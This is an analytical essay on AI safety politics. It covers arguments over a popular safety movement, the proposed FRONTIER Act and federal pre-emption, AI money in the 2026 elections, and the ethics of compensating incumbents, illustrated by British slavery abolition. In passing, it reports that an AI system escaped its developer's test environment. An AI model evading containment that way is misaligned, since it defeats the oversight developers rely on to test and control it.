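The policy writer Anton Leicht, who has also proposed a deal between safety advocates and the technology right, thinks a popular movement for AI safety would do more harm than good. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that it would make existing public support less credible. He says politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as evidence of wider public opinion, and that the evidence is weaker if donors recruited the activists. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, after figures on the populist right such as Steve Bannon had opposed it. Leicht doubts that the opposition would have been as influential if safety groups had organised it.

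His objection applies better to rallies and phone calls, which politicians have to interpret, than to elections. In Zeewolde, for example, nobody needed to ask whether the voters who changed the council were sincere. A movement could also publish its donors and raise more of its money from members, although it would then grow more slowly.

Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Arguments about losing control of AI are complicated, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general. Safety advocates also need to change their demands as the technology changes. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would by now be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can justify moving from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths, but AI safety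 advocates can't do the same because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

Alex McCoy, an organiser with the advocacy group Humans First, replies in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised constituencies will shape the law. Extinction already comes last among the public's concerns about AI, so people who campaign to prevent it may have little influence to lose by joining a coalition. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, thinks they should "take side roads to get to the destination".

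Some indirect campaigns lead to a different outcome than reformers intended, as the one in Uruguay did. A coalition is more useful to safety advocates if its members want the same powers for different reasons. Parents, unions and people worried about catastrophe could all want independent inspectors to see how a company tests its models. An inspectorate could also update technical limits without the movement having to change its demands. But conservatives who distrust bureaucracy, like those in the Engagious tests, may be the hardest to persuade.

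Polarisation is a further risk. One reviewer of Ngo's essay thought it inevitable, though Leicht says little about it. The organising director of PauseAI's American branch told Transformer that the group wants "at all costs" to avoid the kind of party split that climate change produced. Opposition to data centres still crosses party lines in the United States, but in Britain the National Centre for Social Research's *BSA 42* (2025) found that political attitudes already shape people's views of AI. Reformers cannot keep the subject out of politics by staying quiet, because AI investors and executives have put more than $100 million into a campaign network that supports friendly candidates.

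Leicht still favours some public pressure, from separate groups that each speak for a narrow constituency, such as artists on copyright, or Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder for other causes to capture, but they may be easier to buy off. A company could pay artists for their work and so remove an opponent without accepting any limit on its most powerful systems.

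### Do radicals help moderates?

Any large movement will attract some people who use tactics most of the public dislikes. These radicals may help moderates by drawing attention to the issue and making milder demands look reasonable, or hurt them if people blame the whole movement for the radicals' tactics. Researchers call this the radical flank effect.

In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab had the polling company YouGov question the same people before and after. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that support for moderate climate organisations rose and that there were some signs of polarisation. A United Nations climate summit was also in the news that week, so the protest may not explain the whole change.

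A later experiment deals with this problem by assigning people at random. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compares 2,573 people in Britain who read a real news article about a disruptive protest with 649 who read none. The readers saw the environment as a more important issue and supported environmental policy more, but they were less likely to think of themselves as environmentalists. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes similar research, in which extreme protests made people dislike the protesters but could raise concern about climate change.

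Results for other causes are less encouraging at first. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive animal rights protests can make people less sympathetic to animals in the short term, although the group's other research suggests that the backlash fades. All these studies measure opinions, and a change in opinion may never influence legislators.

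Moderates seem most likely to benefit when people can tell them apart from the radicals. Leicht doubts that people could do this in AI safety, because few know the organisations and many of them share donors. Violence is also far more dangerous to a movement than blocking roads. The political scientist Omar Wasow found in *Agenda Seeding* (2020) that nonviolent Black protests in the 1960s moved white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans.

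In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and forbids its members to break the law, but it still had to answer for a stranger's actions. Transformer draws the opposite lesson to Leicht, suggesting that a broad movement might give angry people an alternative to violence. There is little evidence yet for either view.

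### Pressure from outside, negotiation inside

Reformers could also divide the work, with insiders negotiating a deal with an incumbent while outsiders threaten it with something worse. This works only if accepting the deal reduces the threat. A company that fears a strict law has little reason to accept a milder rule if the strict law remains just as likely afterward.

| Situation | Chance of the strict law without a deal | Chance with a deal | Expected cost without a deal | Expected cost with a deal | Company's choice |
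|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners ease off after a deal | 40% | 10% | 20 | 15 | Accepts |
| Campaigners carry on regardless | 40% | 30% | 20 | 25 | Refuses |
| The campaign is weak | 10% | 5% | 5 | 12.5 | Refuses |

Insiders therefore need outsiders who are strong enough to worry the company and willing to stop if the offer is good enough. The climate partnership eventually had no outsiders strong enough to worry its companies. When it formed, companies had good reason to expect a climate law, and both main candidates in the 2008 presidential election supported cap and trade. By early 2010 a law looked unlikely whatever the companies did, as in the last row. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had opposed the House bill as too weak, but they had no realistic chance of getting a stronger one, so the insiders could not use them as a threat.

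Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which combined pressure on Parliament with mass support. In 1792 the abolitionists sent Parliament 519 petitions, but the House of Lords stalled. Public support had made abolition a serious demand, though, and in 1806 the abolitionists' allies in Parliament won a partial ban by presenting it as a measure against Britain's enemies in wartime. A general ban followed in 1807, but that was twenty years after the main abolition committee was founded, and AI reformers may have less time.

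Insiders and outside campaigners can also discredit each other. Insiders undercut a campaign for new laws when their presence reassures the public. The researcher Daniel Filan, quoted in Transformer, remarked that people would suspect something had gone wrong if worried climate campaigners had founded the three largest oil companies. Executives, in turn, trust an insider less if they think she is secretly directing a protest outside their office. Separate funding and open disagreement make both groups more credible, but they also make it harder to agree on which concession would justify ending a campaign. Without that agreement, insiders have less to offer executives.

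### Powerful patrons

Allying with the public does not free reformers from the influence of powerful people. Formosa Deportiva reports that Pull the Plug, a British group that disrupts industry events, has an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, and that technology insiders also fund several other campaigns. These donors may be sincere, but members cannot judge the interests of an anonymous one. Incumbents can also organise the public themselves, as the oil industry did in 2009.

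The coalition's leaders may also want power for themselves. ZNetwork doesn't expect any existing party to stand up to the owners of AI, and calls for a populist movement that would win power by promising to share the gains. A leader who kept that promise would first have to gain control over the companies, and with automated forces he might no longer need the voters who elected him. Reformers could reduce this danger by demanding limits on the government's use of AI as well as on the companies.

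Voters may also leave out people who have no vote, which is part of Bostrom's case against an American national project.

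## What bargains over AI have produced since 2025

Since 2025, reformers in the United States have argued over a proposed bargain. Congress would override many state AI laws (federal pre-emption), as the industry wants, and pass safety rules for the most advanced ("frontier") models, as many reformers want. By December 2026 Congress had not passed any version of it, but the proposed terms had become much more favourable to reformers.

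### State laws in return for federal rules

Technology companies would rather follow one national set of AI rules than a different set in each state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that federal pre-emption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mainly because AI would spread faster and bring in more tax. That figure depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

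The industry's first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, gave reformers nothing in return, and the Senate struck it out in July 2025. In *The Flood*, Leicht calls the alliance against it "almost impossibly broad" because it stretched from loyal Democrats to the kind of people who ran the right-wing site Breitbart News. The alliance included child safety groups, trade unions and populists, who agreed on little except that the moratorium was bad.

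Soon afterwards Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a trade between pre-emption and frontier safety, which Leicht endorsed. Leicht addressed his case partly to the "tech right", the technology investors and officials around President Trump, such as David Sacks. They had gained influence by offering Trump expertise, business connections and money, but brought him few voters. This approach works while the public pays little attention to an issue, but once AI affects jobs, children and electricity bills, politicians with voter support will want to take over. Like Fearon's declining state, the tech right therefore had reason to settle early.

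Leicht told safety advocates that whoever replaced the tech right would be worse. He thought only a public backlash could remove it from power, and that a backlash would put populists who understood little about the technology in charge of AI policy. They would probably stop selling advanced AI to friendly countries, and they would slow its use at home in ways that eventually hurt the workers they meant to protect. Outside advocates would also lose influence, because they can sometimes use one group of Republicans to block the other while those in the White House and in Congress disagree about AI.

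This argument depends partly on what a reformer wants. Leicht concedes that people who think slower deployment makes AI safer have reason to prefer politicians who dislike AI. The rest of the argument is a prediction about who would come next, and he had Republican populists in mind.

According to Leicht, the safety groups that rejected the trade had two reasons. They expected to get a better deal later, as public concern grew and state laws multiplied. They also had to consider allies such as unions and child safety groups, which gain little from rules about catastrophic risk and would not give up state laws on other subjects to get them.

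### How the terms changed

After the moratorium failed in Congress, the White House tried to pre-empt state AI laws without new legislation. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge those laws, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill in the state was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died, although a state House committee had approved it without dissent. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a primary four months later, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

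Colorado replaced its AI law in May, while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure could therefore weaken state laws one at a time. But EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued that a president has no authority to abolish them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The industry still needed Congress for a reliable national rule.

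In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which turned the exchange into proposed legislation. They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Trahan outlined a revision in November.

| Version | What states would lose | What reformers would get |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, July 2025 | Their AI laws, for ten years | No federal safety rules |
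| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Many laws on AI development, for three years | Transparency, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, independent verification |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Audits, licensed verifiers, incident reports, emergency powers |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | The same, with wider incident reporting and audits of AI that helps build new AI |

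The June draft met strong opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, one of them ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children and did not mention the draft's safety rules. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the pre-emption. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* quotes Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI as saying the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

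Some critics liked the draft's safety provisions. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) called them the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the pre-emption of state laws was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good. Campaigners at the Tech Oversight Project saw no benefit in it. In Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*, their director objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

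The July bill met some of these objections. It left states free to protect minors, regulate people who use AI rather than build it, and apply their general laws. One of its sponsors, Scott Peters, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving it (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The November revision came after Democrats won both houses of Congress. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

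So the opponents were right that waiting would improve the terms, though their campaign's contribution is harder to judge. The July changes came within seven weeks of the protests, which suggests that pressure mattered. But AI had also become more alarming in the meantime. Bullock traces a shift in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. When the July bill appeared, another sponsor pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week.

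Better terms also help only if they become law. Democrats will have 56 senators in 2027 and need 60 votes to end a filibuster, so at least four Republicans have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, and they won about 259 House seats. For reformers who think the November version is twice as good as the July one, waiting makes sense only if the November version has more than half the July version's chance of passing. Even then, they have to accept whatever happens in the meantime.

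Nobody knows what chance the earlier versions had. The July bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Leicht thinks the June draft would probably have failed anyway. He worries instead about its effect on other politicians, who saw a colleague offer safety advocates much of what they wanted and get attack advertisements in return. Trahan was not deterred, since she kept working on the bill and moved towards her critics' position. Others may have decided to avoid the subject, but there would be no record of that.

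Leicht's prediction about the tech right's successors has been only partly tested. The backlash he expected came, but it mainly benefited Democrats, and Trahan's revised bill would require more of AI companies than her earlier one did. That counts against his prediction. But he also warned that politicians find it easier to write bold bills than to govern, and the new majority has not yet passed anything.

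He also doubted that anyone who replaced the tech right would stop sales of advanced chips to China, because the chipmaker Nvidia had influence with the president himself. In November 2026 Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned eleven days earlier. But the leaders of both parties in the House then supported adding limits on chip sales to the annual defence bill.

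### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the most detailed offer so far and sets out what each side would get. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties depend on the developer's size. A "large" developer has had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

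Every large developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the plan. For very large developers, a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether the plan is adequate. A company whose plan promised only weak tests could pass the audit by running them, but it should fail the assessment.

The standard for that assessment is looser than it sounds, because a developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes.

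The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. It excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it would do little for a reformer who fears that officials will use AI to concentrate power.

The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside the law until Congress changes it.

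The emergency powers are stronger. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might be able to afford the fine for a single violation, so its executives would take the threat of prison more seriously.

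The emergency procedure would also benefit companies. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Leicht describes American policy in mid-2026 as a licensing regime "by executive fiat", strict on some days and absent on others. The bill would replace it with written findings, hearings and appeals. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also prevent a worried president from acting outside the procedure.

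### Bootleggers and Baptists

Reformers and companies can support the same rule for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article. In the American South, Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could help the bootleggers while using the Baptists' moral arguments to justify the laws.

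This kind of alliance isn't always bad for the moral side, since the shops did close on Sundays. But the two groups care about different details, and the bootleggers usually pay closer attention to the details. A reformer can look for the bootlegger's influence by checking whether the text benefits a company in ways that the public argument for the text doesn't require.

The FRONTIER Act exempts companies from most of its duties until they have spent $1 billion on AI, so it doesn't fit well with the usual suspicion that large companies want AI rules because small ones cannot afford to comply. The largest developers would instead gain relief from state laws. The public argument for the bill is protection from catastrophe, which does not require stopping states from going further than Congress. Trahan's November revision is a useful test because it keeps the safety rules but removes most of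 the relief from state laws. If companies that praised the July bill oppose the revision, they probably wanted the pre-emption.

Companies have a better argument for a federal ceiling than the bootleggers had for Sunday closing. At a debate in December, the trade association's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to state laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith 2026) reports his warning that such conflicts cost small firms the most. A federal floor would still allow stricter state laws to conflict with one another.

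The firms that would inspect AI companies also stand to gain, because the law would create customers for them. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on independent auditing, called the July bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Its interest in auditing does not make that assessment wrong, and it also asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, which would not bring auditors more business.

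Two California bills on auditing that AI companies have supported offer different benefits. SB 813, in its original 2025 version, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Fathom, a non-profit that promoted the idea, hoped expert bodies could update safety standards faster than a legislature. Developers could have chosen whether to apply, and those that won certification would have had a legal defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have made it harder for injured people to win compensation, leaving them with part of the cost. The FRONTIER Act borrows much of this design, including licensed private verifiers, but makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers.

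AB 1405, also from 2025, would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence, but it does not itself require companies to be audited. A developer therefore gives up little by supporting it and benefits if customers trust audits more. Reformers can build on the bill with later laws, but it helps them only if those laws pass.

Illinois's SB 315 places the burden on developers. It differs from earlier laws in California and New York mainly in requiring independent audits, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The June draft in Congress appeared shortly after the Illinois legislature passed the bill, and it expanded the audit requirement. Obernolte and Trahan thus took one of their main safety rules from a state, in a draft that would have stopped states from making new ones for three years. Fiefia said at the December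 debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

### Promises from the companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees. The endorsements do not oblige either company to do anything, but employees who signed the letter can quote these public statements if their employer later rushes AI development.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. The other two steps need agreement from competitors and governments. Anthropic had already given up its promise to pause alone, so it makes sense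 that it committed unconditionally only to the step that would not slow it down much.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that a board committee will achieve little if managers control what it knows, so the external auditor matters more.

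| Bargain | Who could enforce it | Access for outsiders | Cost to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Federal officials and courts | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest | Moderate, but high if officials suspend a model |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The state, once the law is in force | Independent audits | Moderate |
| California's SB 813, 2025 version | The attorney general, over certifiers | Only if a developer applies | Low, with legal protection in return |
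| Embedded evaluators | Nobody outside the company | Potentially the closest of all | Low, unless evaluators publish bad news |
| White House accord | Nobody | An external auditor | Low |

Embedded evaluators could learn more than an auditor who visits once a year, because they could watch decisions as people make them. But a company that invites them can also dismiss them. They will be most useful if they can publish without the company's permission and if the company has to explain any dismissal. Otherwise, whatever they achieve may stay confidential, as did anything Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board.

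The legislatures have acted more clearly than the companies. Illinois passed its audit requirement, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the industry association had asked him to veto it. But nobody has settled how AI audits should work. At the December debate, Schruers said lawmakers still had to decide what an audit would measure, and Butler questioned whether federal agencies had the expertise to oversee AI. Fiefia worried about companies that choose and pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose and pay the auditor for their yearly audit, though neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other.

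Federal inspection would also start slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the law passed to write rules for licensing verifiers, and large developers would have a year to publish their plans and arrange a first audit. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the first audits might not be due until mid-2028. None of the three speakers at the debate predicted a comprehensive law within twelve months. House members from both parties have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures as they happen, but it cannot inspect a company that refuses to cooperate.

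### Money in the 2026 elections

While AI companies and their investors negotiated, they also funded political groups to influence who they would be negotiating with. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic gave significant support to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

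Counts of the spending differ. A tracker that Stan cites found $79 million across 68 congressional seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future supported, with two races still undecided.

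The second record looks better, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help. Competitive races give a better idea of what the money achieved. White (2026) examined the AI and cryptocurrency groups together in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The side they supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election.

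The most expensive election contest over AI was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating him. The campaign also cost the group a second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI's employees protested.

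In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the race in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good to society.

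These results fit Leicht's 2025 prediction that money would help AI companies less than it had helped the cryptocurrency industry. Few voters care about cryptocurrency, so a politician loses nothing by giving its donors what they want. A politician who does the same for AI donors now risks losing votes, and one whom technology billionaires attack can win votes by complaining about it.

But the election was an imperfect test of AI money's influence. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and most Republicans backed by either AI group in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups largely stayed out of most general election contests. Candidates who opposed data centres may have gained little from it in a year when Democrats were winning anyway.

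Even a winning candidate may not deliver what a donor wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Donors face the same commitment problem as reformers because they pay before the election and politicians choose which policies to support afterwards.

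Public First's donors have that problem too, and reformers have the further problem that their largest electoral fund relies on an AI company. So far this does not seem to have made them timid about pre-emption, since Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, led the advertising against Trahan's draft. But the money may soon grow. Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and many of them want to spend on safety. He fears that most of this money will go to a few organisations with one strategy, which will be easy targets for their opponents. He would prefer many separate groups, each able to talk to a different part of the political spectrum.

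Leicht's plan would make it harder for opponents to discredit AI safety as the cause of a single faction. Reformers would still depend on the industry, though, because the money would come from people who had made their fortunes in it. Leicht admits that the plan may look undemocratic, but argues that the money will arrive whether or not anyone prepares for it.

Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but the group may need less money from now on because blocking a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one. A bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, and the group's spokesman said after the results came in that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate."

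## Whether it is right to guarantee the powerful a place

People who can block a reform can often demand concessions for letting it through. A concession may be unjust even if it is the quickest way to get the law. It raises three separate questions: whether the incumbents deserve it, whether reformers may promise it, and whether people outside the deal can reasonably object. The answers can differ. For example, a family may be right to pay a ransom even though the kidnapper deserves prison.

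### The price of abolition

When Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, about 700,000 people remained enslaved in its West Indian colonies. Baker (2024) writes in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* that abolitionists deliberately left slavery alone because they faced a strong lobby of slave owners, the West India Interest, and hoped ending the trade would gradually end slavery too. It did not, and in 1823 they began a new campaign in Parliament.

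The Slavery Abolition Act of August 1833 freed more than 800,000 people and gave their owners £20 million, or about £25 for each person they had enslaved. The total equalled 40 per cent of government spending that year. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) reports that the government borrowed £15 million through a syndicate led by the financiers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and covered the rest by issuing government stock.

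About 46,000 people claimed a share of the compensation, roughly 40 per cent of them women, according to History Workshop's *The Legacies of British Slave-Ownership*. About half the money went to people living in Britain. Dorothy Little, a seventy-year-old widow in Bristol, received £297 for 13 people in Jamaica. Church Times' *Clergy gained compensation equivalent to £46 million today, at abolition of slavery* (2020) reports that 96 Anglican clergymen also received money.

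The enslaved people received nothing. The Act freed children under six, but everyone else had to work without pay for their former owners, as "apprentices", for up to six years. This system ended in August 1838.

### Did the owners deserve it?

Slave owners argued that they had bought a legal form of property in good faith, and that widows, children and lenders depended on the income. Parliament had allowed slavery, so the whole country had some reason to share the cost of ending it. That might justify keeping an elderly widow out of poverty, but it does not justify paying owners according to how many people they held and how much those people's labour was worth, as the government did.

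The enslaved had a much stronger claim on the same grounds, because Parliament's laws had deprived them of their freedom and their wages. The owners' association set this claim aside in 1823, when it resolved that the slave's "abstract Right" to freedom could not affect the master's right to compensation.

Other incumbents deserve more sympathy. A translator whose skills lose their value because of AI has wronged nobody. A harder case is a company that obeys the law but puts other people at risk by building a dangerous AI system.

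### Would abolition have come later?

Reformers can defend compensating slave owners without claiming that the owners deserved it. They can say that a feasible improvement may be worth an unjust payment, and that without compensation the enslaved would have waited longer for freedom. Anson and Bennett describe the money as part of the compromise that helped secure abolition.

It is hard to tell how much longer they would have waited. The owners' lobby had slowed reform throughout the 1820s, but by 1833 it was much weaker. Parliamentary reform had abolished most of the "rotten boroughs", the seats with few voters in which planters had placed their allies. More than 200 of the 658 members elected to the Commons in 1832 had pledged to support immediate abolition. Some 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica had rebelled the previous winter, and reports of the brutal response had strengthened the case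 for acting at once. Viscount Howick, a junior minister at the Colonial Office, had dismissed the owners' claims and drafted his own scheme, though he resigned when a new minister took over. Still, those members made up less than a third of the Commons, and the House of Lords also had to agree.

The deal brought full freedom in 1838. If Parliament would otherwise have passed a law without compensation or apprenticeship by then, the enslaved gained little or nothing from it. If they would otherwise have had to wait until 1843, the deal spared about 800,000 people five years of slavery each, or 4 million years in total, at a cost of £5 for each of those years. Anyone who would still have refused to pay has to explain why the principle mattered more than sparing people those years.

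This defence applies only to what was necessary to get the law passed. Taxpayers provided the money, but part of the owners' compensation was unpaid labour by the apprentices, who were the victims of slavery. The need to satisfy the owners also does not explain why the freed people got no money. Another £1 million would have added 5 per cent to the cost and given each freed person about 25 shillings.

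### Complicity and dirty hands

Reformers who pay an incumbent may seem to accept that he had a right to what he is giving up. Abolitionists argued about this in 1846, when English friends of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, paid his legal owner £150 so that Douglass could go home safely. The American abolitionist Henry C. Wright urged Douglass to disown the bill of sale (*Henry C. Wright to Frederick Douglass, December 12, 1846*). Wright thought that even silence would acknowledge the owner's claim, and that Douglass would have more influence as a man whom the United States still claimed as a slave.

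In *Frederick Douglass John Hardinge Veitch, January 22, 1847*, Douglass replied that the payment would have been wrong if his friends had meant to keep him as a slave, if they had meant to compensate the owner for property they considered rightfully his, or if they had been required to recognise that right. None of these applied, and his friends had written to the owner that they denied his right to the money. Douglass compared them to a merchant who hands his purse to a pirate to save his life.

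The 1833 Act fails Douglass's test because its full title promised compensation to "the Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves", which recognised the right that his friends had denied. Douglass could also refuse the deal made for him, whereas nobody asked the 800,000 enslaved people whether they accepted theirs. Reformers who have to pay an incumbent can still avoid endorsing his claim, although he may want the endorsement as much as the money. History Workshop argues that compensation confirmed the slave owners' respectability.

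Reformers sometimes have to do wrong themselves, as well as reward others who have done wrong. *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) calls this the problem of dirty hands. Walzer imagines an honest candidate who can win an important election only by promising school building contracts to a corrupt local party boss. He thinks the candidate should make the deal, but will be guilty of a real wrong when he does.

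Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, find this confused. If the deal is the best available choice, they say, the candidate has done nothing wrong, and his guilt is at most a useful feeling that stops people from breaking good rules too easily. Walzer replies that a politician who believed this would soon stop feeling guilty, so guilt would no longer restrain him. He adds that people who break a moral rule for a good reason usually make excuses as well as giving the reason, which suggests they think the rule still applies.

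The disagreement affects what reformers owe afterwards. Walzer cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may still have a "duty to make reparations". On this view, an abolitionist who accepted apprenticeship to secure emancipation would have owed the apprentices something, perhaps a campaign to end it early. A utilitarian could support the same duty because reformers will agree to less harm if they know they will have to repair it.

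Walzer also distrusts politicians who only suffer in private, because they set their own punishment. He prefers a definite penalty that other people can see. Reformers could follow this advice by stating publicly, when they sign a bargain, who will lose from it and what they will do for those people later.

### Rewarding people for being in the way

The 1833 payment went to people who could obstruct abolition, and none of it went to the people slavery had harmed. Such payments may encourage others to obstruct reforms. Suppose a reform is worth 10 a year to the public and its opponents can delay it for four years. Paying them 15 is better than losing 40. But if the payment encourages opponents of two later reforms to demand 15 each, the total cost is 45, and reformers would have done better to wait out the first delay.

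The danger is smaller if nobody can acquire more of what the reformers are buying out. The editor who printed Douglass's letter added that freeing a slave in Maryland would not lead to the enslavement of someone else, because the United States had banned the foreign slave trade. Britain had banned its own slave trade in 1807, so colonists could not legally import more people to claim compensation for in 1833. By contrast, a government that paid companies to shut down dangerous AI systems would give them a reason to build more. It could limit payment to systems that existed before it announced the scheme, but companies might expect another scheme later.

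### People who had no voice

A person outside a bargain can reasonably object to a burden it imposes on them if reformers could have avoided it without placing an equal burden on somebody else. The apprentices could object on this basis, since Parliament could have required their former owners to pay them wages. Jamaica's rebels had already risked their lives for freedom, so nobody could assume they would accept six more years of unpaid work.

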